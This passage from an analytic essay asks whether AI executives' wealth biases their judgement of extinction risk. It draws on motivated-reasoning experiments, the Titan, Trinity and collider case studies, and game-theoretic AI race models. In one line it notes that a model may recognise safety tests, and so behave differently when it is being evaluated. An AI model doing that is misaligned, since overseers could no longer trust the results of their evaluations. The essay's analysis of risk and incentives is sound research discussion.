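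The evidence on higher stakes is mixed. In the second experiment, raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made people more anxious but increased the bias by only 2.7 points, a change that could easily have been due to chance. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that self-deception may be partly automatic, so that people deceive themselves as much as the evidence allows without weighing the harm it will do or how much better they will feel.

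### Workers returning during the pandemic

Orhun, Cohn and Raymond (2024), in *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk*, studied a more serious danger outside the laboratory. In May 2020, they surveyed American workers whose employers would soon require them to return to their workplaces during the COVID-19 pandemic. Needham (2022), in *Workers returning to the office soon become more optimistic about COVID-19 safety*, reports more than 3,800 respondents. The workers had different return dates and did not choose them, so the researchers could compare people who were about to go back with people who had longer to wait.

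Those who were about to return were more optimistic about the risk of infection at work and about how ill they would become if they caught the virus, but less optimistic about the risk at home. Orhun and colleagues found that these differences were larger among older workers and those with medical conditions that made the virus more dangerous. Orhun thought they were "trying to make themselves feel better by deadening their worries."

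These results support the critic's claim about high stakes better than the experiment with £5 losses does, because the workers were judging a danger that could kill them. The people with the most to fear changed their beliefs most. Needham reports that income made no difference, but the study did not test whether a larger reward for returning would have changed beliefs more.

The workers had little choice about returning, though, so they had less reason than an executive to estimate the risk accurately. They could wear masks or keep away from colleagues, but they couldn't eliminate the danger. The comparison also doesn't show which group's estimates were more accurate. The returning workers may have become too optimistic, or the people at home may have been too pessimistic because that helped them feel glad to be home.

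### When the motive is money

People might underestimate a danger to themselves because they dread it. For shareholders to underestimate it more than other people do, their financial interest must also affect their beliefs.

Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein reviewed some of the best-known evidence in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). They and their colleagues had asked pairs of people to negotiate over a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver. The researchers assigned each person in a pair to one side and gave both the same evidence from a real case. Before negotiating, each person privately guessed what a judge had awarded and earned a small bonus if the guess was close. Pairs that couldn't settle had to accept the judge's award and pay legal costs.

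The people on the motorcyclist's side guessed about $18,600 more than those on the driver's side, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When people read the evidence before learning which side they were on, the difference fell to about $6,900 and only 6% of pairs failed to settle. An interest therefore seems to affect people mostly while they interpret the evidence. An AI researcher who studied the dangers before owning any shares may have a more reliable view of them than one who studied them afterwards.

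This experiment shows that having a side biases judgement, even when people have a reason to be accurate. Money may not have been the only cause, because people who argue for a client may also start to sympathise with him. The participants also did not risk their lives by guessing too generously what a judge would award.

Islam (2021), in *Motivated Risk Assessments*, tested the effect of money more directly, and with a real danger. During the pandemic, he gave 434 people café vouchers worth either €10 or €1.50, assigned at random. Compared with the others, people with the larger vouchers lowered their estimates of the risk before going to a café, and they went more often. Islam found no sign that they had looked for more information or planned to go at quieter times.

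Since the vouchers were random, the extra €8.50 is a convincing explanation for the difference. In the same study, Engelmann and colleagues also found that people changed their beliefs about the risk to others, but not to themselves. They take this as a sign that participants wanted to feel better about endangering other people, rather than to calm fears for their own health.

The shared-downside argument requires that money leave people's judgement of danger to themselves intact. That may hold for a café visitor, who can believe that he is at risk while other people are safe, because these are different risks. But extinction would kill everyone together, so an executive who lowers her estimate of the danger to others to avoid feeling guilty has to lower her estimate of the danger to herself as well.

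### Studies that found no effect

Other experiments found that money had little or no effect on beliefs. In *Belief Updating* (2021), Kai Barron gave participants good and bad news about their chances of winning a larger prize and measured how much each piece of news changed their beliefs. If they were deceiving themselves, they should have responded more to good news than to bad, but he found no such difference.

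Guy Mayraz assigned people to profit from either a rise or a fall in a price and paid them for predicting it. They tended to predict prices that would benefit them. But Engelmann and colleagues report that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez could not reproduce this result in 2022 and found that people were too pessimistic instead. Alexander Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks.

These results are relevant to wealth because they concern money alone, but most of them concern money that people might gain. In their fifth experiment, Engelmann and colleagues described the same payments in two ways. They gave 300 people £16 and took away 50 pence each time one pattern appeared. Another 300 people started with nothing and received 50 pence each time a pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to end with £8.

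People who stood to lose money were about 14 points less accurate on the patterns that would cost them money. Those who stood to gain showed a small bias in the opposite direction and missed some of the patterns that would have paid them. The researchers think some of these people were hedging, because a person who reports a bad pattern can still win the accuracy bonus if no gain comes. Among people who said they liked taking risks, this opposite bias was small and could have been due to chance.

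If fear of loss distorts beliefs, the way a founder thinks about her shares may matter. If she already regards $20 billion as hers, she will see a delay that halves the share price as a loss of $10 billion. An employee who has just joined and hopes to become rich may see the same delay as a smaller gain. In the break-even calculations, the employee who wasn't yet rich had more reason to accept a risk of death, but these experiments suggest that the founder who is already rich may have more trouble believing in the risk. This is a guess, because no one has compared founders with new employees.

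People can also be biased about their own abilities. Bénabou describes two studies in which participants learned how their intelligence compared with others'. They responded less to bad news than to good, and many paid to avoid learning their exact rank. The bias disappeared when the ranks were assigned at random and so did not reflect their intelligence. An AI founder who owned no shares might therefore still have trouble accepting that her life's work was dangerous.

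### Conditions that strengthen or weaken the bias

People deceive themselves more easily when the evidence is ambiguous. In each of the first four experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, the gap between safe and threatening patterns was larger when the patterns were harder to judge. The probability of extinction from AI is much harder to judge than a tilted pattern. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that it is very difficult to establish how likely such a catastrophe is, although recent surveys suggest that many machine learning researchers put it above 10%. An executive who wants to believe the probability is 1%, or 20%, can find serious researchers who agree.

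Feedback often fails to correct a bias. Bénabou cites a study by Choi and Lou of mutual fund managers, who could see each year how well their investments had done. The managers traded more actively after a good year, as if they had become more confident, but didn't cut back by a similar amount after a bad one, and their later results suffered. AI executives get much less feedback about extinction than fund managers do about returns. Each release that doesn't end in disaster may make them more confident, though a release with a 2% risk of disaster would also probably end safely.

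A long delay can strengthen or weaken the bias. In Bénabou's model, a longer wait for the outcome makes hope and dread matter more and the eventual harm from a mistake matter less, so a disaster 20 years away should be easier to deny than one next month. But Orhun and colleagues found that workers became more optimistic as the danger approached, presumably because a distant danger had not frightened them much. An executive might sincerely worry about AI in general and become more relaxed as a particular launch approached.

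The shared-downside argument treats survival as a very large reward for judging the risk correctly, so the most relevant evidence is whether rewards improve accuracy. Engelmann and colleagues raised the accuracy bonus by up to 200 times, from 5 pence to £10. People said they concentrated harder, and they took longer to answer. In the first three experiments they became no more accurate and no less biased, apparently because the pattern they were judging had already vanished, so the extra effort didn't help.

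The dot task was different because people had up to 40 seconds to look and could count the dots. The larger bonus reduced the bias among the 154 people who said they sometimes counted. The 36 who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no clear bias, whereas the 214 who never counted were right 73% of the time and remained biased. People chose whether to count, so those who did may already have been more careful. But the results fit the idea that rewards reduce bias only when extra effort brings better evidence.

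If an AI company's executives want to know whether a model can break into a computer network, they can pay for more tests and get a better answer, at least if the model doesn't recognise the tests. They can't run such tests to find out whether machines more capable than people would stay under human control. An executive's strong wish to live might therefore make her estimate of the hacking risk accurate but do little to correct her estimate of the extinction risk.

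Some simpler remedies also help. In another version of the lawsuit experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff asked people to list the weaknesses of their own side's case before negotiating. The difference between the two sides' guesses fell from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35% to 4%. An AI company could ask its executives to write down the best arguments that a launch is dangerous. It could also take the estimate from people who own no shares in it, which would remove the financial motive but not the fear or the pride.

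### From £10 to $20 billion

Researchers cannot randomly assign $20 billion fortunes to founders to test their effect. The largest prizes in these experiments were worth about as much as a meal. Engelmann and colleagues estimate that self-deception cost participants up to about 87 pence in the second experiment, or roughly ten minutes' pay. People may well take more care when a mistake could kill them, and an executive has months to think and many advisers to consult.

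The experiments also don't cover a wide enough range of stakes to show whether a fortune a billion times larger causes more bias. If bias depends on whether people have something to lose but not on how much, as the second experiment suggests, a founder with $20 billion may be no more biased than an engineer with $200,000 in shares, or a manager who fears losing his job. Limiting the size of executives' fortunes would then do little good. If people instead deceive themselves in proportion to what they stand to lose, as the formula implies, founders should be much more biased than their staff.

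Fear also makes the effect of wealth hard to isolate, because it affects people who own no shares in AI companies. If everyone finds extinction unpleasant to think about, then AI founders, clerks and regulators may all underestimate it. Owning shares would matter only if it made the founders' error larger than the others'. Some people also have reasons to overestimate the danger. A researcher's grants may depend on it, or an author may have predicted disaster for years. So a founder's low estimate and a critic's high one may both be biased, and the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of wealth.

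Comparing a person's beliefs before and after they became rich would be more useful. AI leaders have published some estimates, but their evidence about the technology changed as their wealth did. Their memories are also an unreliable record of how their views have changed. In the café experiment, people with larger vouchers remembered their earlier estimates of the risk as lower than they had been, compared with people who had smaller ones. A founder in the same position could sincerely deny that money had changed her mind, even if it had.

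## People who took fatal risks with and without money at stake

Experimenters can't ask people to risk their lives for a fortune. But some people have gone ahead with projects that could have killed them, despite warnings from others. Some had money in the project and some didn't. If only shareholders had been careless, wealth would be an obvious possible explanation. If people without shares took similar risks, other motives must sometimes be enough to make people take them.

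### The Titan submersible

On 18 June 2023, Stockton Rush, the co-founder and chief executive of OceanGate, piloted the company's submersible Titan towards the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down in the North Atlantic. He had an expert on the Titanic and three customers with him. About an hour and a half into the dive, the hull collapsed and all five died instantly. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes the disaster as preventable.

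OceanGate's business plan affected the design. Submersibles that go this deep are usually spheres, which spread the pressure evenly but typically hold no more than three people. OceanGate built a cylinder for five. It used carbon fibre, which is light, because Rush thought transport was the largest cost of running a submersible. By 2022 a place on a Titanic dive cost $250,000. With a pilot and an expert aboard, the cylinder had room for three customers, where a three-person sphere had room for one, so a dive at full price could bring in $750,000 instead of $250,000.

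The aircraft maker Boeing studied a carbon-fibre hull for OceanGate in 2013. Its engineers thought the idea was feasible but needed much more research and testing. They specified a hull seven inches thick. The Titan's final hull was five inches thick and lacked the diagonal layers of fibre in Boeing's design. Boeing also recommended scanning the hull for hidden defects, but former OceanGate employees told the Coast Guard that the company had inspected it only by eye. No national authority or independent inspection body had certified the Titan.

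### What Rush had heard about the danger

In 2018 Rush fired David Lochridge, who ran OceanGate's marine operations and had refused to approve the submersible. Lochridge had listed 27 safety problems, including missing bolts and flammable materials. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency but dropped the complaint after Rush sued him, according to ExplorersWeb's *Deep Investigation Reveals Startling Details of OceanGate ‘Titan’ Disaster*. The viewport's designer had rated it to only 650 metres and said Rush refused to reconsider it. Members of the Marine Technology Society, a professional body, also wrote to the company that year to urge independent checks on its testing.

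OceanGate's first director of engineering later refused to sign off on the Titan's first hull, which had suffered damage and produced worrying sensor readings. He testified that this angered Rush, who fired him. But OceanGate did cancel its 2019 Titanic expedition, losing a $1.1 million sponsorship deal, and built a second hull.

On 15 July 2022, as the Titan was coming up from a dive with its second hull, people inside it and in a small boat above heard a loud bang. Rush told staff that the submersible had probably shifted in its frame. A contractor who wasn't satisfied with this explanation took her concerns to the director of administration. She says the director told her that she lacked an "explorer mindset", which the director disputes. The Titan dived to the Titanic again four days after the bang.

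The U.S. Coast Guard believes that layers of the carbon fibre had separated. Sensors had recorded a lasting change in how the hull responded to pressure, but OceanGate's staff plotted the readings against time instead of depth, which hid the change. The dive logs also showed many more cracking noises in 2022 than late in the 2021 season, when the hull had become quiet. Rush had often said that his sensors would give plenty of warning if a quiet hull became noisy again, so by his own test the Titan was in danger.

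After the 2022 season, OceanGate left the submersible outdoors in a Newfoundland car park for more than six months, in temperatures from −17 to 29°C. A supplier offered to wrap it for 1,750 Canadian dollars, but OceanGate did not accept. The last director of engineering wanted to bring it home and look for cracks inside the hull, but the company said it could not afford the shipping. He resigned in early 2023. Rush left the job vacant, so the next expedition had no director of engineering who could refuse to approve it.

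### Rush's money and the company's

OceanGate was running out of money by then. It spent customers' payments as they arrived and could not afford to refund them. Before the 2023 season, it asked employees to go without pay for a while. Between June 2022 and May 2023, Rush advanced the company $1.85 million, more than anyone else.

The company also hired a cheaper support ship, which had to tow the Titan instead of carrying it on deck. The ship towed the submersible almost 3,000 nautical miles over the season, and engineers could hardly inspect or repair it at sea. Before the last trip, the Titan had not completed any dive away from its launch platform that year.

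The Coast Guard concluded that financial pressure had increased the risk in 2023. But most of the main causes it named were engineering and maintenance problems, such as poor design and testing and continued use of the Titan after incidents that had probably damaged it. It also blamed a workplace in which the threat of dismissal discouraged people from raising concerns.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reached similar conclusions. According to its wording as quoted by NDTV, the probable cause was an inadequate engineering process that never established the hull's strength and durability. OceanGate therefore kept using a damaged vessel. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) also criticises the company's analysis of its sensor data and the weakness of American rules for such vessels.

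Rush's finances were very different from those of an AI founder with $20 billion in shares. The Titan and its launch equipment were together worth only about $4.2 million, and his immediate financial risk was losing the money he had already invested.

The break-even formula roughly shows how much risk that could justify. Suppose Rush had $10 million and would lose $2 million of it if OceanGate failed (both figures are invented). With the 4% yield used earlier, saving the company would justify up to a 2.7% risk of death on the logarithmic curve, or 0.4% with γ at 2. The second hull had reached the Titanic's depth 13 times before it failed on the way down to the wreck. If every such dive had been equally dangerous, the risk would have been about one in 14, or 7%. This estimate is crude because the hull was probably weakening, making later dives more dangerous. But 7% is above both break-even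 risks, so a selfish man who knew the odds would have let the company fail.

Rush could also have stayed on the ship. Other people had piloted some of the 2022 dives, and a chief executive who understood the danger and wanted only the income could have sent one of them. Like the mortgage managers who bought houses just before the crash, Rush put himself at risk when he didn't have to, which is good evidence that he thought the Titan was safe enough.

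The waiver that Rush's customers signed gave the number of dives as "fewer than 90", but the hull they were about to use had made only 35. The Coast Guard says Rush exaggerated the testing and the safety margins. He could have lied to customers to sell dives and still believed in the submersible.

Money is unlikely to fully explain why Stockton Rush believed the Titan was safe, though it may have contributed. When he dismissed Lochridge's warnings in 2018, OceanGate had recently announced that it had filled 54 places on its first Titanic expedition, worth more than $5 million. The company's desperate savings on storage and shipping came later, and it was years before it asked staff to forgo their pay. Overconfidence probably led Rush to build the Titan as he did, and lack of money made it harder to stop using it.

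Rush also had few people around him who could change his mind. He controlled most of what OceanGate's board heard. One director, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, could not remember any board member objecting at a meeting, and told investigators that Rush was still a hero to him. Rush set the safety limits and made the final decisions on dives without adequate checks, according to a passage of the report quoted by The Daily Beast.

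### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

The scientists who built the atomic bomb during the Second World War faced a danger to everyone on Earth, and they had no financial stake in the result. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, which is mostly nitrogen. If an explosion made the air hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, heating the surrounding air until the reaction spread across the planet.

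Emil Konopinski, working with Teller and others, compared how fast fusion would add energy to hot air with how fast radiation would carry it away. The reaction could spread only if the air gained energy faster than it lost it. If a patch of air gained 10 units of energy from fusion in the time it took to lose 16, for example, it would cool and the reaction would die out. The physicists deliberately assumed that nitrogen fused very easily, and still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered.

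A calculation like this produces a safety margin instead of a probability. The physicists had made assumptions that made a disaster seem more likely, so small errors in their figures would not matter much. A larger worry was that they might have overlooked some other way for the reaction to spread. In their 1946 write-up, after the first bombs had exploded, they concluded that such a fire was unlikely. They still called for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

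Bomb designers later made a serious mistake of this kind. They expected the 1954 American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo to release energy equal to about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released about 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. The mistake shows that experts with every reason to be careful can leave out something important, though it doesn't cast much doubt on Konopinski's result, which has a different physical basis.

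The first atomic bomb test, known as Trinity, took place in New Mexico in July 1945. Hours beforehand, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether a successful explosion would destroy the world, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, was annoyed at first but later decided that the joke had calmed people's nerves. The bets are at least as consistent with scientists who had seen the calculation and no longer took the danger seriously as with the reckless scientists sometimes described in retellings.

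The scientists had strong reasons to go ahead, including wartime rivalry and the wish to see years of work succeed. Nobody would have lost a fortune if Groves had postponed the test, but he was under considerable pressure not to, because President Truman would have begun negotiating with the Soviet Union and Britain at Potsdam without knowing whether he had a working bomb. Only people inside a secret project could check the risk, and the billions who shared it did not know that anyone had raised the question.

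### Compton's three in a million

The best-known figure for an acceptable risk of ending the world comes from Arthur Compton, a physicist who directed much of the early work on the atomic bomb. He wrote in his memoirs that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk destroying humanity. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who published an interview with him in 1959, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of disaster was more than about three in a million, and the calculations then produced a slightly lower figure.

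Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, rejected this story in the 1970s. He said that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that the calculations had ruled the disaster out altogether. Konopinski's method partly supports Bethe, because comparing two rates of energy flow would not produce a probability such as three in a million. Compton may still have had such a limit in mind, or he may have offered it to Buck years later as an illustration.

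Even as an illustration, the figure is relevant to the shared-downside argument. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a risk of three in a million meant nearly 7,000 deaths on average. The danger to Compton alone was very small. At today's official American value of a statistical life, an average person would pay about $43 to avoid it. Compton was presumably thinking of everybody else when he set such a strict limit, since fear for his own life would have let him accept a much larger risk.

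### Particle colliders and the end of the world

Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, before they started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine in New York State that smashes gold nuclei together. Some people worried that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks. The wrong kind of strangelet could convert the nuclei it touched into more strange matter until the whole Earth had been converted.

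Several unlikely things would have to be true for this to happen. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), by the law professor Eric Johnson, quotes a list by the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson. Strangelets would have to exist, which is conceivable. They would have to be reasonably stable, which is unlikely, and negatively charged, although theory strongly favours a positive charge. And RHIC would have to be able to make them, which Glashow and Wilson thought exceedingly unlikely.

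Two groups of physicists tried to support this reasoning with evidence from space. High-energy particles called cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If collisions like those at RHIC produced deadly strangelets, the Moon would probably have turned into strange matter long ago. The survival of the Moon and the stars therefore puts an upper limit on the danger.

The physicist Adrian Kent's paper *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* criticised these limits, which depend on assumptions about how strangelets form and how fast they move. A strangelet created by a cosmic ray would hit the Moon's rock at high speed and might break up, whereas one created by two colliding beams could be moving slowly enough to survive. The Moon might then have been safe from a danger that threatened the Earth.

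Kent also thought the limits were too high to be reassuring even if they were correct. One group put the chance of catastrophe below one in 50 million and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". With 6 billion people alive, that limit allowed for up to 120 deaths on average. The other group's most cautious limit allowed for up to 60,000. Kent calculated that a standard consistent with established policy on radiation hazards would permit a risk of at most about one in 10 billion a year.

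The upper limit is only the most the risk could have been, and the real risk may well have been zero. Kent writes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that he wanted to test how well the safety arguments held up, not to argue that the risk was too large. Scientists usually tolerate a 1% chance that a conclusion is wrong, but he points out that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming when the conclusion is that an experiment won't destroy the world. He recommended that a second group look for flaws in the case for safety.

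The group working for RHIC's laboratory replied that its case had never depended on evidence from the Moon alone. It considered the theoretical reasons compelling enough to rule out a disaster, and in the published version of its review it declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. This reply answered the objection about the limits, but it also made the group's case depend more on the theory being right.

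The Large Hadron Collider, which the European laboratory CERN started near Geneva in 2008, raised a similar fear about tiny black holes. CERN's physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had already caused far more collisions of this kind on Earth than the machine ever would. Critics replied that black holes made by cosmic rays would fly straight through the planet, while some made in the collider might stay and grow. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano then showed that certain very dense stars would have stopped even the fast black holes, and those stars still exist. This was a good reply because it addressed the objection and did not depend on the theory that small black holes evaporate.

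Both colliders have run for years without destroying anything. This only weakly supports the safety reviews, because a machine with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster would almost certainly have caused none so far either. I also doubt that the physicists' fear of death made their reviews much stricter.

An average American would pay about 28 cents to avoid a one-in-50-million chance of death, so people who thought only of themselves would have had little reason to ask for a lower limit.

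### The interests of the people who checked

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Johnson asks how a court should handle a claim that an experiment could destroy the planet. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider had sued in the United States to stop it, but the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction and never ruled on the danger. Johnson suggests that a judge, who can't check the physics, could instead examine the people who did, and ask whether their jobs or reputations depended on the answer and whether their field was prone to groupthink.

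CERN was open to this criticism because most of the physicists who wrote its 2008 safety report worked there. They owned no shares in the collider, but many particle physicists had planned their careers around it. If they had found it dangerous, they would have lost years of work and embarrassed their colleagues.

CERN's defenders could reply that few people outside the field understood the physics well enough to judge it. A committee of scientists from other institutions reviewed the report and endorsed it. Unlike the bomb scientists, the collider physicists published their arguments, so Kent and others could criticize them. Publication makes a biased argument much easier to catch, though it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

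The RHIC reviews show that it can be hard to tell which conclusion a reviewer's interests favor. Johnson notes that a delay at RHIC could have benefited CERN, its European competitor. The group that called its limit safe and stringent had ties to CERN, so it might have gained from raising the alarm. It still concluded that RHIC was safe, which makes its verdict more credible. However, CERN was planning similar collisions, and a scare over RHIC could have delayed those too.

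### Thomas Midgley's lead poisoning

The chemist Thomas Midgley had money and a career at stake when he developed leaded petrol for General Motors in the 1920s. He insisted that it was safe, although he had given himself lead poisoning, as the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It mentions. In 1924, after workers making the additive had died, he washed his hands in it in front of reporters. Because he recovered from the poisoning, he may have concluded that careful people could handle lead safely.

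The same supplement describes the statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker whose work helped the tobacco industry's defenders argue that cigarettes might not cause lung cancer. Fisher died of colon cancer, which is more common among smokers, though nobody can say whether smoking caused it. He enjoyed smoking, which gave him an everyday reason to doubt the danger.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who could have died | What the people in charge could gain | Warnings | Who checked the risk |
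|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | Rush and his passengers | Income, the company's survival, fame | Staff, outside experts, sensor data | Nobody independent |
| Trinity | Everyone | A weapon, scientific success | Teller's question | Project physicists, in secret |
| RHIC and LHC | Everyone | Discoveries, careers | Outside critics, lawsuits | Mostly physicists in the field, in public |
| Leaded petrol | Midgley, workers, the public | Sales, career | Workers' deaths, his own illness | Company scientists and a government panel |

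The Titan refutes the claim that sharing a danger always makes people careful, because Rush shared the danger with his passengers completely and it did not make him careful. The bomb and collider scientists show that people will proceed with a project that might conceivably end the world even when they own no part of it. They are poor examples of recklessness, though, because they investigated the danger first and had good reasons to think it was tiny or non-existent.

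These cases can't show how often people are careless despite sharing the danger, because they are famous for going wrong or for what was at stake. The Coast Guard notes that commercial submersibles had a strong safety record when operators followed the established rules. The pilots of those submersibles would also have died if the hull failed, and most were evidently careful, although inspections and industry standards may explain this more than fear does.

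Cases of people without shares taking fatal risks don't prove that shares are harmless. Suppose 1,000 people run projects that could kill them, and 200 of them own shares. If 20 of the shareholders and 40 of the other 800 ignore serious warnings, a historian who collected only the reckless cases would find twice as many people without shares as with them. But 10% of the shareholders would have been reckless, compared with 5% of the others. The historian could calculate those rates only by also counting the people who listened to the warnings, who are rarely recorded. Records of extinction risks would also omit any project that killed everyone, because nobody would survive to write about it.

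OceanGate's history allows a closer comparison, because Rush twice faced much the same danger of dying with his passengers if a damaged hull failed. In 2019 a director of engineering refused to approve a damaged hull, and the company cancelled its expedition. In 2023 it had another damaged hull and no director of engineering, and Rush dived. The company also had much less money in 2023, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having no director of engineering from the effect of having less money.

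## Competition over who builds first

OceanGate removed the danger to its customers when it cancelled its 2019 expedition, because no other company was waiting to take them down in an equally weak submersible. An AI founder who cancels a launch may not remove any danger. If a rival builds a similar system a few months later and it kills everyone, she dies anyway, having given up a fortune. The shared-downside argument assumes that holding back would lower the risk, which may be false when companies are competing.

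### "Someone else will build it"

Hunter Ash argued for racing in a post on X. Countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, so each can deter the other. But people who fear AI think that building a system more capable than humans is the same act as "firing" it. A country that holds back would therefore have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built one that worked. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a treaty would be unstable, partly because a country that fell months behind might never catch up. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, quotes both and disagrees with them.

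Ash and Aschenbrenner were writing about countries, but an executive can say the same about other companies. The break-even formula shows what this does to a selfish founder. It assumed that she certainly lives if she holds back. Suppose instead that a rival would then build an equally dangerous system with probability q. Her chance of dying is p if she goes ahead and q × p if she doesn't. If r stands for u(W₀)/u(W₁), her break-even risk becomes

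p* = (1 − r) / (1 − qr)

When q is zero, this is the original formula. When the rival is certain to build, the break-even risk is 100%, however small the gain, because she faces the same danger whether or not she builds, and building makes her richer.

For a gain like the $4 billion that each Anthropic co-founder made in about a day, the break-even risk on the logarithmic curve rises from about 1.1% to about 10% if the founder thinks a rival is 90% likely to build anyway. With γ at 2, the same belief raises it from 1 in 840,000 to 1 in 84,000. On that curve, she would accept a 1% risk only if she were about 99.99% sure that the rival would build.

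The reasoning is much weaker for someone who counts other people's lives. If the system has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a rival is 90% likely to build it anyway, holding back lowers the risk to humanity by only a tenth of a percentage point, but that would still save 8 million lives on average. A selfish founder ignores those lives, as Grace's externality argument implies.

The argument that "someone else will build it" also leaves out timing. Suppose the rival would launch a year later, with a 20% chance of killing everyone. By waiting, the founder gains a year of life in the 20% of cases that end in disaster, or 0.2 years on average. On the logarithmic curve, an extra $4 billion is worth more to her than that time, but with γ at 2, the time is worth far more than the money.

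### Cutting safety to get ahead

A race can also make each company's system more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

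Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams, so a team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0 and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

When no team knows how skilled it or anyone else is, they all choose the same level of safety:

s = μ / (e × n)

Here n is the number of teams, and μ (mu) is the greatest skill a team could have, measured on the same scale as safety. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. A team that takes slightly less care is more likely to win, and the greater its enmity, the more it values winning. But taking less care also adds danger in the cases where it would have won anyway. The formula gives the level of safety at which these two effects balance.

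With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity reduces it to zero, while having five teams instead of two raises it to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the risk. If each of the two teams learns its own skill, the chance of disaster rises to 67%, because a weak team cuts safety to catch up. It is also 67% if both teams know each other's skill as well as their own, because the leading team then takes only as much care as its lead allows.

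Money can produce enmity even without hatred. A purely selfish founder values a rival's success at what her own life would be worth to her after losing the race, as a fraction of what it would be worth after winning. Her enmity is therefore 1 − u(W₀)/u(W₁), the same as her original break-even risk. Armstrong and colleagues do not make this connection. If she would have $20 billion after winning and $2 billion after losing, her enmity is about 0.14 on the logarithmic curve and 1/16,000 with γ at 2.

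With two such founders and μ at 1, both would choose complete safety on either curve. If μ were only 0.1, so that skill mattered much less than cutting corners, the chance of disaster would be about 65% on the logarithmic curve and still zero on the curve with γ at 2. So money alone can make a race very dangerous if the teams are closely matched and $20 billion is worth a good deal more to its owner than $2 billion. If either condition failed, the race would be dangerous only if the teams had a stronger reason for enmity, such as national rivalry or a belief that the other side would misuse its victory.

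### When shared ruin cancels out

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that dislike disaster still have some reason to be careful. Tan (2025) reaches a bleaker result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, revised in May 2026. He models a preemption race, a contest where most of the prize goes to whoever acts first. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower.

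Tan's model has five quantities:

- V is the value of AGI if it works as intended.
- π (pi) is the probability that it does. Otherwise it causes a global catastrophe.
- D is the cost of the catastrophe to each player.
- I is what the leader spends to deploy.
- S is the share of the prize that goes to the follower.

The leader can expect

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D

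Both lines contain the term (1 − π)D, because the catastrophe harms the two players equally. A player who compares leading with following therefore finds the same expected loss on both sides, and it cancels out. Suppose the winner takes everything, so that S is zero. Leading is then better than following if πV is greater than I, which means that the prize is above

I / π

This is the race threshold, and it doesn't depend on D. Without a rival, a player would compare deploying with doing nothing, which is worth zero. Deploying would then be worthwhile only if the prize were above the break-even threshold,

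(I + (1 − π)D) / π

With a deployment cost of 1, an 80% chance that AGI is safe, and a loss of 100 for each player in a catastrophe, the race threshold is 1/0.8, or 1.25. The break-even threshold is (1 + 20)/0.8, or 26.25. For any prize between the two, a player deploys to avoid coming second, despite expecting a net loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

For example, a player who deploys for a prize of 10 gains 8 on average from success, loses 20 on average from catastrophe and pays 1, for an expected loss of 13. The follower has an expected loss of 20. Each player would therefore rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if neither deployed. If the catastrophe became twice as bad, the break-even threshold would rise to 51.25, but the race threshold would stay at 1.25. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region and does not make the players more careful.

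### Where equity enters

The players in Tan's model are countries, whose prize for winning includes military and political power. We can apply the model to an executive by letting V be what winning is worth to her personally.

Suppose a salaried manager values the effort and worry of going first at minus 1, and the pay and reputation from winning at 1. Her prize is below the race threshold of 1.25, so she lets the rival go first. If the company gives her shares that raise her prize to 10, she races. Without a rival, those shares would not be enough, because her fear of death would hold her back for any prize below 26.25. When the rival is certain to deploy, that fear no longer affects her choice, so the shares are enough to make her race.

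This is the clearest way wealth could affect a choice about extinction, and it doesn't depend on how quickly extra money loses value as a person gets richer. Tan's players value each extra dollar equally, but on any of the curves used earlier, someone who faces the same chance of death either way still prefers to be richer.

The race threshold is so low, though, that many other motives could exceed it. A manager who cared about fame, scientific success or her country's power might value winning at 5 even if she owned no shares, in which case taking away her equity would not change her decision. Rivalry lets wealth influence the decision, but it also makes it easier for someone without wealth to decide the same way.

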